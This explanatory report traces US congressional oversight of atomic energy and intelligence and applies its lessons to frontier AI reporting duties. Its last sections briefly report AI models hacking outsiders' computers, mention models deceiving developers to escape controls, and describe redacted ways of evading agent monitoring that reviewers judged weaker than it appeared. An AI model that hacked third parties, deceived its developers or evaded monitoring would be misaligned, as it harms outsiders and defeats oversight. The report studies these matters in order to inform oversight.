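# Legislative oversight of secret technologies: lessons from atomic energy and intelligence committees for frontier AI

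## Secret technologies and the committees built to watch them

Legislative oversight is a legislature's work of checking how officials carry out the laws it has passed and correcting them when they stray. In the US Congress, most of this work falls to committees, groups of members who specialise in one subject. Nuclear weapons and spying are hard to oversee because their details are secret by law and difficult for non-specialists to follow, so Congress set up special committees for them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), with nine members from each chamber, oversaw US nuclear policy from 1946 to 1977. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977, oversee the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, now poses a similar problem,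 and members of Congress are discussing a committee for it. How much of the older committees' design would suit AI depends on why Congress needed those committees.

### Patrols, alarms and secrecy

The Constitution does not mention oversight. *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function* (Oleszek, 2004) cites the historian Arthur Schlesinger's view that the framers understood the power to make laws to include the power to see whether officials carried them out. In 1946 Congress wrote this duty into law, requiring its committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their charge. Many members find the work tedious and thankless. Lee Hamilton, who served in the House for 34 years, observed that most members put constituents' requests and new bills ahead of it.

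McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that much of this apparent neglect was a sensible choice of method. They distinguished two kinds of oversight, which Loch Johnson (2003) defines in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures through which citizens and organised groups can inspect an agency's decisions, accuse the agency of departing from Congress's aims, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Congress does little of the examining, and members act when somebody complains. Fire alarms suit busy politicians better because other people do most of the searching and voters are grateful to members who settle their complaints.

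Scholars disagree about how much Congress relies on alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz found that it used them more than patrols. The political scientist Joel Aberbach, using data from later Congresses, found more patrolling. He attributed the change to a public that had lost faith in government and rewarded members who looked for failures. But his figures cover only domestic policy, where many others besides the committees also monitor agencies.

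Congress can rely on outsiders to raise an alarm only if they can see the harm, are free to talk about it and have some reason to. The 2007 scandal at Walter Reed, the Army's hospital in Washington, met those conditions. Patients and their families could see the neglect, and reporters from *The Washington Post* could talk to them. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, contrasted the case with intelligence in an interview for Grossman and Simon's *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (2008). He pointed out that journalists, not the Pentagon or the veterans' department, had brought the problem to Congress. He called intelligence "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who follow nearly everything else the federal government does.

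In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Amy Zegart uses counts of interest groups to show how few watch intelligence. A 2008 directory listed 25,189 interest groups, of which 1,101, about 4 per cent, dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and intelligence is a small part of foreign policy. Arms makers could lobby openly for the F-22 fighter, a $28 billion programme, but makers of spy satellites had to lobby behind closed doors. A member of Congress with a satellite factory in their district or state could say little about it to voters.

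The remaining source of information is people inside the agencies, who take a risk if they speak. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was monitoring international phone calls and emails without warrants. Congress began to scrutinise the programme publicly after that. Grossman and Simon found it sobering that members had depended on a leak because Congress's own classification rules kept them from rousing public opinion. The executive usually responds to leaks by investigating the source and attacking the leaker's character, which makes further leaks less likely.

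With few alarms, committees have to rely on routine checks, but secrecy makes it hard for members to know where to look. Mike DeWine, a former senator, said of intelligence officials that "they answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions". Members also gain nothing at home from this work. Zegart recalled in an interview with Good Authority, a politics website, that the former CIA director Michael Hayden had told her no one ever gets a bridge built by serving on an intelligence committee. Grossman and Simon noticed a worse effect. Members win public credit only once a failure is public, so they are rewarded for responding to disasters rather than preventing them.

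Hearing counts fit this account. Zegart counted the hearings of fifteen House and Senate committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees came last in every year but one. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs 104. These counts leave out phone calls, staff visits and, as Zegart concedes, plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing. But nearly all of the more than eighty officials, legislators and congressional staff she interviewed also thought intelligence oversight was bad and getting worse.

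### Types of committee and their legal footing

A standing committee is a permanent committee of one chamber that writes and considers bills in a fixed subject area. The House has 20 and the Senate 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular task, usually by resolution. Select committees may be temporary or permanent, and some consider bills. A joint committee has members from both chambers. Today's four permanent joint committees study subjects or do administrative work, such as supervising government printing, and do not consider bills.

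The committees that oversee secret subjects don't fit neatly into the usual types of congressional committee. Kaiser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, calls the two intelligence committees hybrids because their members rotate, as on a temporary select committee, but they send bills to the floor, as standing committees do. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) was even more unusual. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with power over legislation, so its 18 members could draft a bill and put the same text before both chambers.

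| Committee | Type | Created by | Seats at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946) | Joint, with power over bills | Statute | 18: nine from each chamber, at most five of the nine from one party |
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1976) | Select, with power over bills | Senate resolution | 15: eight from the majority party, seven from the minority |
| House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (1977) | Select, with power over bills | House resolution | 13: nine from the majority party, four from the minority |

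A committee's legal basis matters as much as its type. A simple resolution needs the approval of one chamber, and a concurrent resolution needs the approval of both. Neither goes to the president or has the force of law outside Congress. A statute must pass both chambers and be signed by the president or passed over a veto, but it binds the executive branch.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the nuclear programme, had a statutory duty to keep the JCAE "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the JCAE as a model, quotes an earlier internal memorandum arguing that the AEC might have ignored this duty if it had appeared only in a resolution. Others thought the distinction made little practical difference. Later history supports the memorandum's argument. The House and Senate used the same words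 in the resolutions that created their intelligence committees, and in 1980 Congress put the duty into a statute, the Intelligence Oversight Act.

Creating a committee by statute gives the president a say over the body that will watch his own officials, whereas a chamber can adopt a resolution by itself and start work. But resolutions are harder to use for changing a committee once other laws refer to it. Statutes now name the two intelligence committees as the recipients of particular reports, and Kaiser notes that a concurrent resolution merging them could not amend those laws directly. The chambers would have to change their own rules to transfer the old committees' powers to the new one.

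### The atom, 1945–46

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) came out of a dispute over who should control atomic energy. During the war, the Army's Manhattan Project had built the bomb with money hidden in other agencies' budgets. The chairmen of the House and Senate appropriations and military affairs committees got the money through Congress and kept the secret. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who wrote the standard study of the JCAE, thought this informal arrangement might have been the model for the committee.

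On 6 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill, short on detail, for a board of executive officials to handle atomic power. The same day, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee of Congress to study the whole subject. The Senate adopted Vandenberg's resolution without debate. In the House, allies of President Truman preferred to leave the matter with existing committees and the military, and the House never passed the resolution.

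Truman's administration then backed a bill that the War Department had drafted and that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored. It would have put all sources of atomic energy under a powerful commission subject to military influence. The War Department counted on its friends in each chamber's Military Affairs Committee, and the House sent the bill there at once. In the Senate, several members objected that the world would take the same referral to mean that atomic energy was only a weapon. The fight over civilian or military control thus began as a dispute about which committee should get the bill.

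McMahon took advantage of the deadlock and, with Vandenberg's help, persuaded the Senate on 22 October to set up a special committee with power over legislation. He became its chairman although he was a freshman senator. The Senate limited the committee to 11 members after Vandenberg argued that a larger group would spread responsibility too thinly and that the military would be more willing to trust a small one with secrets.

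On closer reading, the White House found that the May–Johnson bill gave the new agency's administrator broad authority and left the president little power to dismiss him or the commissioners, so Truman privately withdrew his support. On 20 December McMahon introduced a bill that put atomic energy under a civilian commission, overseen by a joint committee of Congress, whose members the president could remove. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946. The House passed it on 20 July by 256 votes to 79, after supporters of the military version failed to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, on 1 August.

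Neither chamber spent much time debating the joint committee. Members argued instead about patents, business, and whether the new commission could keep secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce of Connecticut said many colleagues felt torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it. The Congressional Research Service suggests this unease explains why so many members accepted such a strong oversight committee.

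The Act's short provisions on the committee did not settle which chamber would supply the chairman or how bills would reach the floor of each chamber. The committee was fairly passive for its first three years and began to lead only in late 1949. Its later dominance owed as much to particular members and circumstances as to the text of the law, so copying the text may not produce the same results.

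### The intelligence committees, 1974–77

Congress created the CIA in 1947. In April 1948 a member of the House proposed a joint committee to oversee it, but such proposals failed for nearly thirty years. Special subcommittees of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees provided limited oversight instead. Representative Albin Norblad said in 1963 that his subcommittee met once a year for two hours and accomplished virtually nothing. When James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, offered Senator John Stennis a full account of operations abroad in 1973, Stennis told him to go ahead with them but not to tell him about them. Later research suggests that there was more oversight in these years than such stories imply, as Oleszek notes, but it was informal and relied on trust.

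The press raised the alarm. Between October and December 1974, *The New York Times* published a series of articles alleging that the CIA had spied inside the United States. That year Congress also learned that the agency had worked to overthrow Chile's president, Salvador Allende, although its officials had told members otherwise. Vietnam and Watergate had already weakened confidence in the presidency.

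Three inquiries followed in 1975. President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church, and the House set up one that Otis Pike later chaired. The investigators uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders, illegal mail openings and wiretaps, drug experiments on unwitting people, and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. The Church Committee also obtained records of Cointelpro, an FBI programme that ran smear campaigns from 1956 to 1971 against civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and white supremacists. Pike's committee paid more attention to what intelligence cost and how well it worked, and it fought the White House over documents. The House voted in January 1976 not to publish the committee's report, which then leaked.

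Cointelpro had lasted fifteen years, and the FBI had already closed it by the time senators read the files. Oversight that depends on someone raising an alarm can be this slow when the people under attack cannot tell who is attacking them. The inquiries concluded that Congress needed permanent oversight committees, and the Senate created its committee in May 1976 and the House in July 1977. Johnson records strong opposition from the intelligence agencies, from the Armed Services committees, which stood to lose authority, and from many other members. The new committees brought together most of the scattered oversight work. They also gave Congress members and staff assigned to patrol the agencies, which it had lacked since 1947.

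### The 9/11 Commission's proposal

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to investigate the 2001 attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It recommended either a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) or a single committee in each chamber that would both authorise and fund intelligence programmes. Under either option, it wanted a small committee with no term limits and a staff that worked for the whole committee rather than for one party.

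Kaiser gives the arguments for and against a joint committee. Supporters expected a single panel to act faster, share secrets with fewer people, make clear who was responsible, and reduce the time agency heads spent repeating themselves to Congress. Opponents replied that two committees, with different constituencies and election calendars, catch things that one would miss, and that Congress would have no second opinion if a single committee grew too friendly with the agencies.

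Some also doubted that Congress could rebuild the JCAE. It had never operated while different parties controlled the two chambers. Most members of Congress in its day had little knowledge of atomic energy and even less interest in it, so they deferred to the committee. The Congressional Research Service thought such deference unlikely on terrorism because nearly every member had strong views on it. That objection applies at least partly to AI. The technical detail is obscure, but members will want their own say on jobs, schools and elections.

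Congress declined both options. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have barred Congress from adjourning until each chamber had adopted one of them. The Senate instead passed a resolution in October 2004 that ended term limits on its intelligence committee, cut the committee from 17 members to 15, and called for a new intelligence subcommittee within Appropriations, which kept control of the money. In 2007 the House added an advisory panel to its own Appropriations Committee and gave three of the panel's 13 seats to members of the intelligence committee. Grossman and Simon point out that the public had pressed hard for changes to the executive branch but hardly at all for changes to Congress, and Representative John Murtha said that no one at home had asked him about it.

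### Government secrets and company secrets

These committees oversaw government agencies, and the government could decide whether to keep or release the secrets involved. In 1946 the state controlled atomic energy so tightly that House members complained the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would shut private enterprise out of the technology and its patents. The committees' powers followed from this government control. Senators on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the president's nominees to the AEC. The committee eventually authorised the agency's programmes each year, and Congress could require the agency by law to keep the committee informed.

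The Senate does not confirm the chief executive of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, and Congress does not vote its budget. The company's secrets include its training methods, the results of its in-house tests and its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make a model work. It protects them mainly through trade-secret law and employment contracts rather than government classification. The difference between a resolution and a statute matters more here. A chamber can create a committee by resolution and give it the power of subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, but Congress would need a statute to make a company report regularly without a subpoena.

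AI is easier to watch than spying in one respect. Companies sell their models to the public, so users, journalists and academics can find faults in a released product and complain about them, as fire-alarm oversight requires. Developers and their critics can also lobby openly. But outsiders cannot examine a model that a company is still training or keeps for its own use, and they cannot read safety tests that the company does not publish. To oversee unreleased models and unpublished tests, a committee would depend on insiders about as much as the intelligence committees do, and those insiders would be employees whose contracts, and often shares, give them reasons to keep quiet.

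## How committees get access to secrets and what they may pass on

A company can keep its test results from Congress until a committee demands them, but federal agencies that handle atomic and intelligence secrets have to volunteer information. Congress first wrote that duty into section 15(b) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) "fully and currently informed with respect to the Commission's activities". The AEC therefore could not choose which activities to describe, or wait until they were over to describe them. A duty to volunteer information helps when members do not know what to ask about.

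Another subsection let the committee use the agencies' own information, facilities and staff. Executive privilege is the president's claim to keep advice and deliberations confidential. Green and Rosenthal, whose study the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought it became "almost meaningless" between the committee and the AEC.

From 1951 the AEC also had to notify the committee before acting on some matters. It could not exchange restricted atomic data with another country until the proposal had been before the committee for thirty days with Congress in session. Later amendments applied similar waiting periods to certain long-term power contracts and some decisions about classification. Members could therefore object in time to change the outcome, and the AEC often settled differences with them beforehand.

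The 1946 clause bound only the AEC, although the armed forces held and planned to use the weapons. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department, which then had to volunteer information about everything it did to develop or apply atomic energy. All other government agencies had to provide any information on atomic energy that the committee requested, but did not have to volunteer it.

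Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, found that his access to nuclear secrets depended on which committee he sat on. He had served on Armed Services for eighteen years and also sat on Foreign Relations, yet the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept its atomic weapons overseas. He learned how many weapons the military had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them only after he joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) in 1971.

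Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, withheld some information from the committee. He also advised President Eisenhower on atomic energy, and he argued that sharing the information would compromise his confidential advice. The statute made no exception for such advice, but it set no penalty for withholding information. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who led the opposition to Strauss on the committee, therefore relied on political pressure. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the next year the Senate rejected him as secretary of commerce by 49 votes to 46. His successor at the AEC, John McCone, had to assure the committee at his confirmation hearings that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

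### Safety doubts about the Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a consortium led by the Detroit Edison electricity company applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was to be a breeder reactor, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. In June the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it lacked the information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC did not publish the report.

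Members of Congress learned of the experts' doubts when Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, mentioned them in testimony to House appropriators. Anderson, by then chairman of the JCAE, asked for a copy of the experts' report. The AEC offered one on condition that the committee keep it confidential. Anderson refused because accepting would have stopped him from using what he read. He then alerted the governor of Michigan to the experts' doubts. The AEC issued a construction permit on 4 August over Murray's dissent. Trade unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

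Congress had changed the rules well before that ruling. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, better known for limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, established the safeguards panel in law and required it to review every application for a power reactor. The Act also required the AEC to publish the panel's reports, apart from classified passages, and to hold a public hearing on each application even if nobody objected. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in the Fermi reactor and part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

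The AEC had been willing to inform the committee on its own terms, so a stronger duty to inform it would not have settled the dispute. People living near the reactor also needed the report, and the committee could not have passed it on if it had promised to keep it secret. After 1957, local officials, unions and newspapers could read the experts' doubts and complain, whatever the committee did.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

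Congress took much longer to create a similar duty for intelligence. A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role in it. Until 1974 the CIA decided largely for itself which members of Congress to tell about such operations, and some members preferred not to know. The Hughes–Ryan amendment, enacted in December 1974, barred the agency from spending money on a covert action unless the president found it important to national security and described it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". Because the law required this approval, called a finding, the president could no longer deny responsibility for an operation he had approved.

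Hughes–Ryan entitled six committees to these reports, the foreign affairs, armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, and the two new intelligence committees raised the number to eight. The CIA complained that so many readers made leaks likely. In the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, Congress cut the list to the two intelligence committees and in exchange entitled them to more information. Agency heads had to keep them "fully and currently informed" of all intelligence activities, including significant ones they expected to carry out. They also had to report illegal activities and significant failures, and supply any information the committees requested.

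The 1980 Act qualified this duty in two ways. Agencies could limit what they shared out of "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which left room for argument about how much detail to give. In extraordinary circumstances affecting the country's vital interests, the president could limit advance notice of a covert action to eight people, now known as the Gang of Eight: the chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, the speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain the delay.

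President Reagan exploited the vague deadline. On 17 January 1986 he signed a finding that approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the director of the CIA not to notify Congress. The committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. The Justice Department then argued that the words "in a timely fashion" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress.

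In 1991 Congress required presidential findings authorizing covert action to be in writing and barred them from approving an operation after the fact, as an earlier Reagan finding had tried to do. The law also covered any agency the president used for covert action, closing a gap the White House had used when National Security Council staff ran operations. Congress kept the requirement of notice "in a timely fashion" for operations not reported in advance. The members who negotiated the bill understood this to mean within a few days, but President George H. W. Bush did not accept that the Constitution held him to any fixed period.

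A further change in 2010 requires a president who tells only the Gang of Eight to notify the other committee members that he has done so and describe the subject to them in general terms. After 180 days he must either open the finding to the full committees or explain in writing why he still cannot.

### Surveillance without warrants

Warrantless surveillance after the September 2001 attacks showed how little a few informed members of Congress could do. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The White House began briefing the four leaders of the intelligence committees that month, and later sometimes briefed House and Senate leaders too. Other committee members learned of the programme from the leak in December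 2005.

The leaders who attended could not discuss what they heard with colleagues, staff or lawyers. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand on 17 July 2003. He said that without staff or counsel to consult he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The programme continued, and he kept a sealed copy of the letter so he could later prove he had objected.

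The secrecy also made it hard to establish what members had agreed to. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that part of the programme was legal, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told senators in 2007 that the consensus among the leaders had been to continue the programme. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, who had all attended, disputed his account. No congressional staff attended to take notes, so the public had only the participants' memories to rely on.

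The briefings probably did not satisfy the law. The Gang of Eight exception covers covert action, but agencies must inform the full committees about intelligence collection. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made this argument to Bush in January 2006 after attending such briefings. The administration maintained that it had told the right people. It agreed to brief both full committees in May 2006, the day before the Senate committee was due to question Michael Hayden, Bush's nominee for CIA director, who had run the NSA when the programme began.

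When a president notifies only a few members of Congress, who cannot consult an expert or tell a colleague, those members have little chance of spotting a legal flaw or gathering votes against a programme, yet the president can say that Congress knew. Limiting notice does reduce the risk of leaks, and a president might otherwise tell Congress nothing.

### Briefings in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes have been about whether the administration informs Congress in time, and whether it informs both parties. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said he had no notice before American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In October 2025 the administration briefed Republican senators on its strikes against boats it accused of carrying drugs and left out Democrats, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee. Separate rules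 govern notice of open military action, but the committees rely on the same officials for notice of secret activities.

Routine intelligence reports to Congress have also stopped at times. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), a Reuters article based on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, reported that members and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, after the strikes on Iran, and again after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Her team had accused members of leaking to the press. In 2025, her office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections. Jay Clayton, who succeeded her in August 2026, resumed those briefings.

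The law gives the committees no quick remedy when reports stop. A duty to inform them also covers only analysis that exists. Banco and Landay found that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the eighteen agencies, and that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Three current or former officials told them that some analysts avoided conclusions at odds with the White House's views. The director's office replied that output had stayed close to its historical level. AI oversight could have a similar gap, because a developer that never tests its model for a dangerous ability could comply with a duty to report test results and have nothing to report about that ability.

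Agency staff can sometimes go around their superiors. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can complain to an inspector general, an agency's internal investigator, who has fourteen days to assess it. The agency head then has seven days to send the complaint to the intelligence committees. This process can also be slow. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that Congress had still not received a complaint that an official had filed against Gabbard the previous May, partly because officials disagreed about how to share such highly classified material. Members of the Gang of Eight saw a redacted version soon afterwards.

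### What members may pass on

The JCAE shared very little of the secret information it received. It saw restricted data that no other committee could see, and from 1954 it could classify information it had produced. The Congressional Research Service counts this exclusive access among the main sources of the committee's power, because other members of Congress lacked the information to dispute its recommendations. Kaiser lists the committee's good record of keeping secrets among the reasons later reformers admired it.

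The JCAE's monopoly ended when Congress abolished the committee. Weeks later, in September 1977, Congress transferred the JCAE's right to information to other committees. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* requires the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work "fully and currently informed". The Defense and State departments must do the same for the committees that handle nuclear energy as a national security matter.

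The intelligence committees are less isolated than the JCAE was because some of their members must also serve on other committees. The Senate committee must include one member of each party from each of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. The House committee needs at least one member from each of the equivalent House committees. These members can recognise when a secret matter affects their other committee's work, though they still need authority to share the details.

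Every member of the House must swear not to disclose classified information except as the rules allow, while senators take no such oath. Kaiser notes that the House committee also sets stricter conditions than the Senate committee for members of other committees who want to read its files.

The Senate gave its intelligence committee a procedure for publishing secrets against the executive's wishes. Under section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the 1976 resolution that created the committee, the procedure has four steps:

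1. The committee votes that releasing the information would serve the public interest.
2. If the information is classified and the executive wants to keep it secret, the committee notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object personally in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
4. If he objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes.

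In the House, the committee can release information if the president raises no objection within the same period. If he objects, the full House decides by majority vote.

The Senate has never voted to overrule a president under section 8. The Senate committee usually negotiates with the executive over what to delete, as it did before publishing the summary of its study of CIA detention in 2014. The House committee first used its own procedure in 2018, when its Republican majority voted to release a memorandum criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FBI objected publicly, but Trump welcomed the release and did not block it. The procedure therefore worked when the president and the committee's majority agreed, but nobody has yet shown that it works when they disagree.

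A member who opposes a secret programme can object in the briefing, write to the president, or try to persuade the committee to restrict the programme in law or cut its money. Speaking publicly is harder. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that when Americans learned of this interpretation, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He could not describe the programme, and few people understood what he meant until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the details in June 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

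The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents courts from punishing members of Congress for what they say or do as part of their legislative work, even if they reveal secrets. Senator Mike Gravel relied on the clause in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and entered them in its record. But each chamber can discipline its own members. Under Senate Resolution 400, the Senate ethics committee investigates leaks of intelligence and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion.

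Committees can impose their own penalties. Representative Michael Harrington of Massachusetts read secret testimony about the CIA's operations in Chile and wrote to senior colleagues in 1974 to demand an investigation. The contents reached the press, and the House Armed Services Committee later barred him from its classified files.

### What AI developers must report

Frontier AI developers have no general duty to inform Congress. The closest thing to a federal reporting rule was an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president power over industry, to make companies report to the Commerce Department on their largest training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had completed a permanent rule.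 Some developers have voluntarily agreed to let federal testers examine their models, but they can withdraw.

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. But these disclosures are written for investors, so they may leave out dangers to the public that don't threaten the share price.

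State law sets the most detailed duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its fullest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

| What a large developer must disclose in California | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed every year, with significant changes published within 30 days |
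| A report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | The public | By the model's release |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
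| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 it must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary every year. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

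Neither law requires anyone to give Congress information. A state official may choose to send it a report, and members can read whatever the companies publish, as anyone else can.

The California law also covers less than the 1946 clause did. The AEC had to report its activities, whereas a developer reports incidents above a high threshold and summaries of its own risk assessments. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls counts if the deception points to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into strangers' computers without injuring anyone might therefore fall outside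 the definition.

Congress has had to rely on a company's voluntary account of incidents in which its AI models hacked outsiders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including one about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that the incidents, which involved its Claude models, were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that account, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the letter better. The committees could not easily check the original account because they had no right to the underlying records unless they issued a subpoena.

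Calvin also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress overrides the state rules without creating its own reporting duty, it could end up with less information than it can get now.

Congress could require companies to report to it directly. Lobbyists have had to do this since 1995, filing reports with the clerk of the House and the secretary of the Senate. AI developers' reports would be far more sensitive. In the 1970s federal courts allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give companies' trade secrets to committees that formally requested them, on the presumption that members would protect the secrets. Companies would have some reason to doubt this, because a member who read a training method aloud in the Senate would have the same immunity as Gravel, and the company could not sue the member.

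A release procedure like section 8 might reassure them. The company would get notice and a few days to object, and the chamber would make the final decision. Unlike a president, a company has no constitutional authority over national security, so Congress would have less reason to defer to its objection. But members would have to consider whether publication would help the company's competitors, including foreign ones.

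### Evidence withheld from the public

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from the company's models as of July 2026 and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. The company released a redacted version in August. The redactions included specific ways of evading its monitoring of AI agents, because the details might otherwise reach search engines and the data used to train future models.

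METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a fuller version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

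After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of Congress who had only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic had a plausible reason for each kind of deletion, since publishing the gaps in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them, but the deletions also hid the evidence most damaging to the company's case.

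The reviewers also had limited access, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and depended on the company's account of its own tests. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. In response to the company's comments, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology but did not change their conclusions. The nuclear regulator has had no comparable veto over its safeguards panel since 1957, because the law requires it to publish the panel's reports.

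Deletions were more extensive in the next review, even though METR had wider access by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made deletions and whether METR's findings depended on the deleted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

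That right to describe the gaps is useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also described every deletion that was important to its conclusions. Outsiders can see that the two organisations differ about the threshold but cannot examine all the evidence behind the difference.

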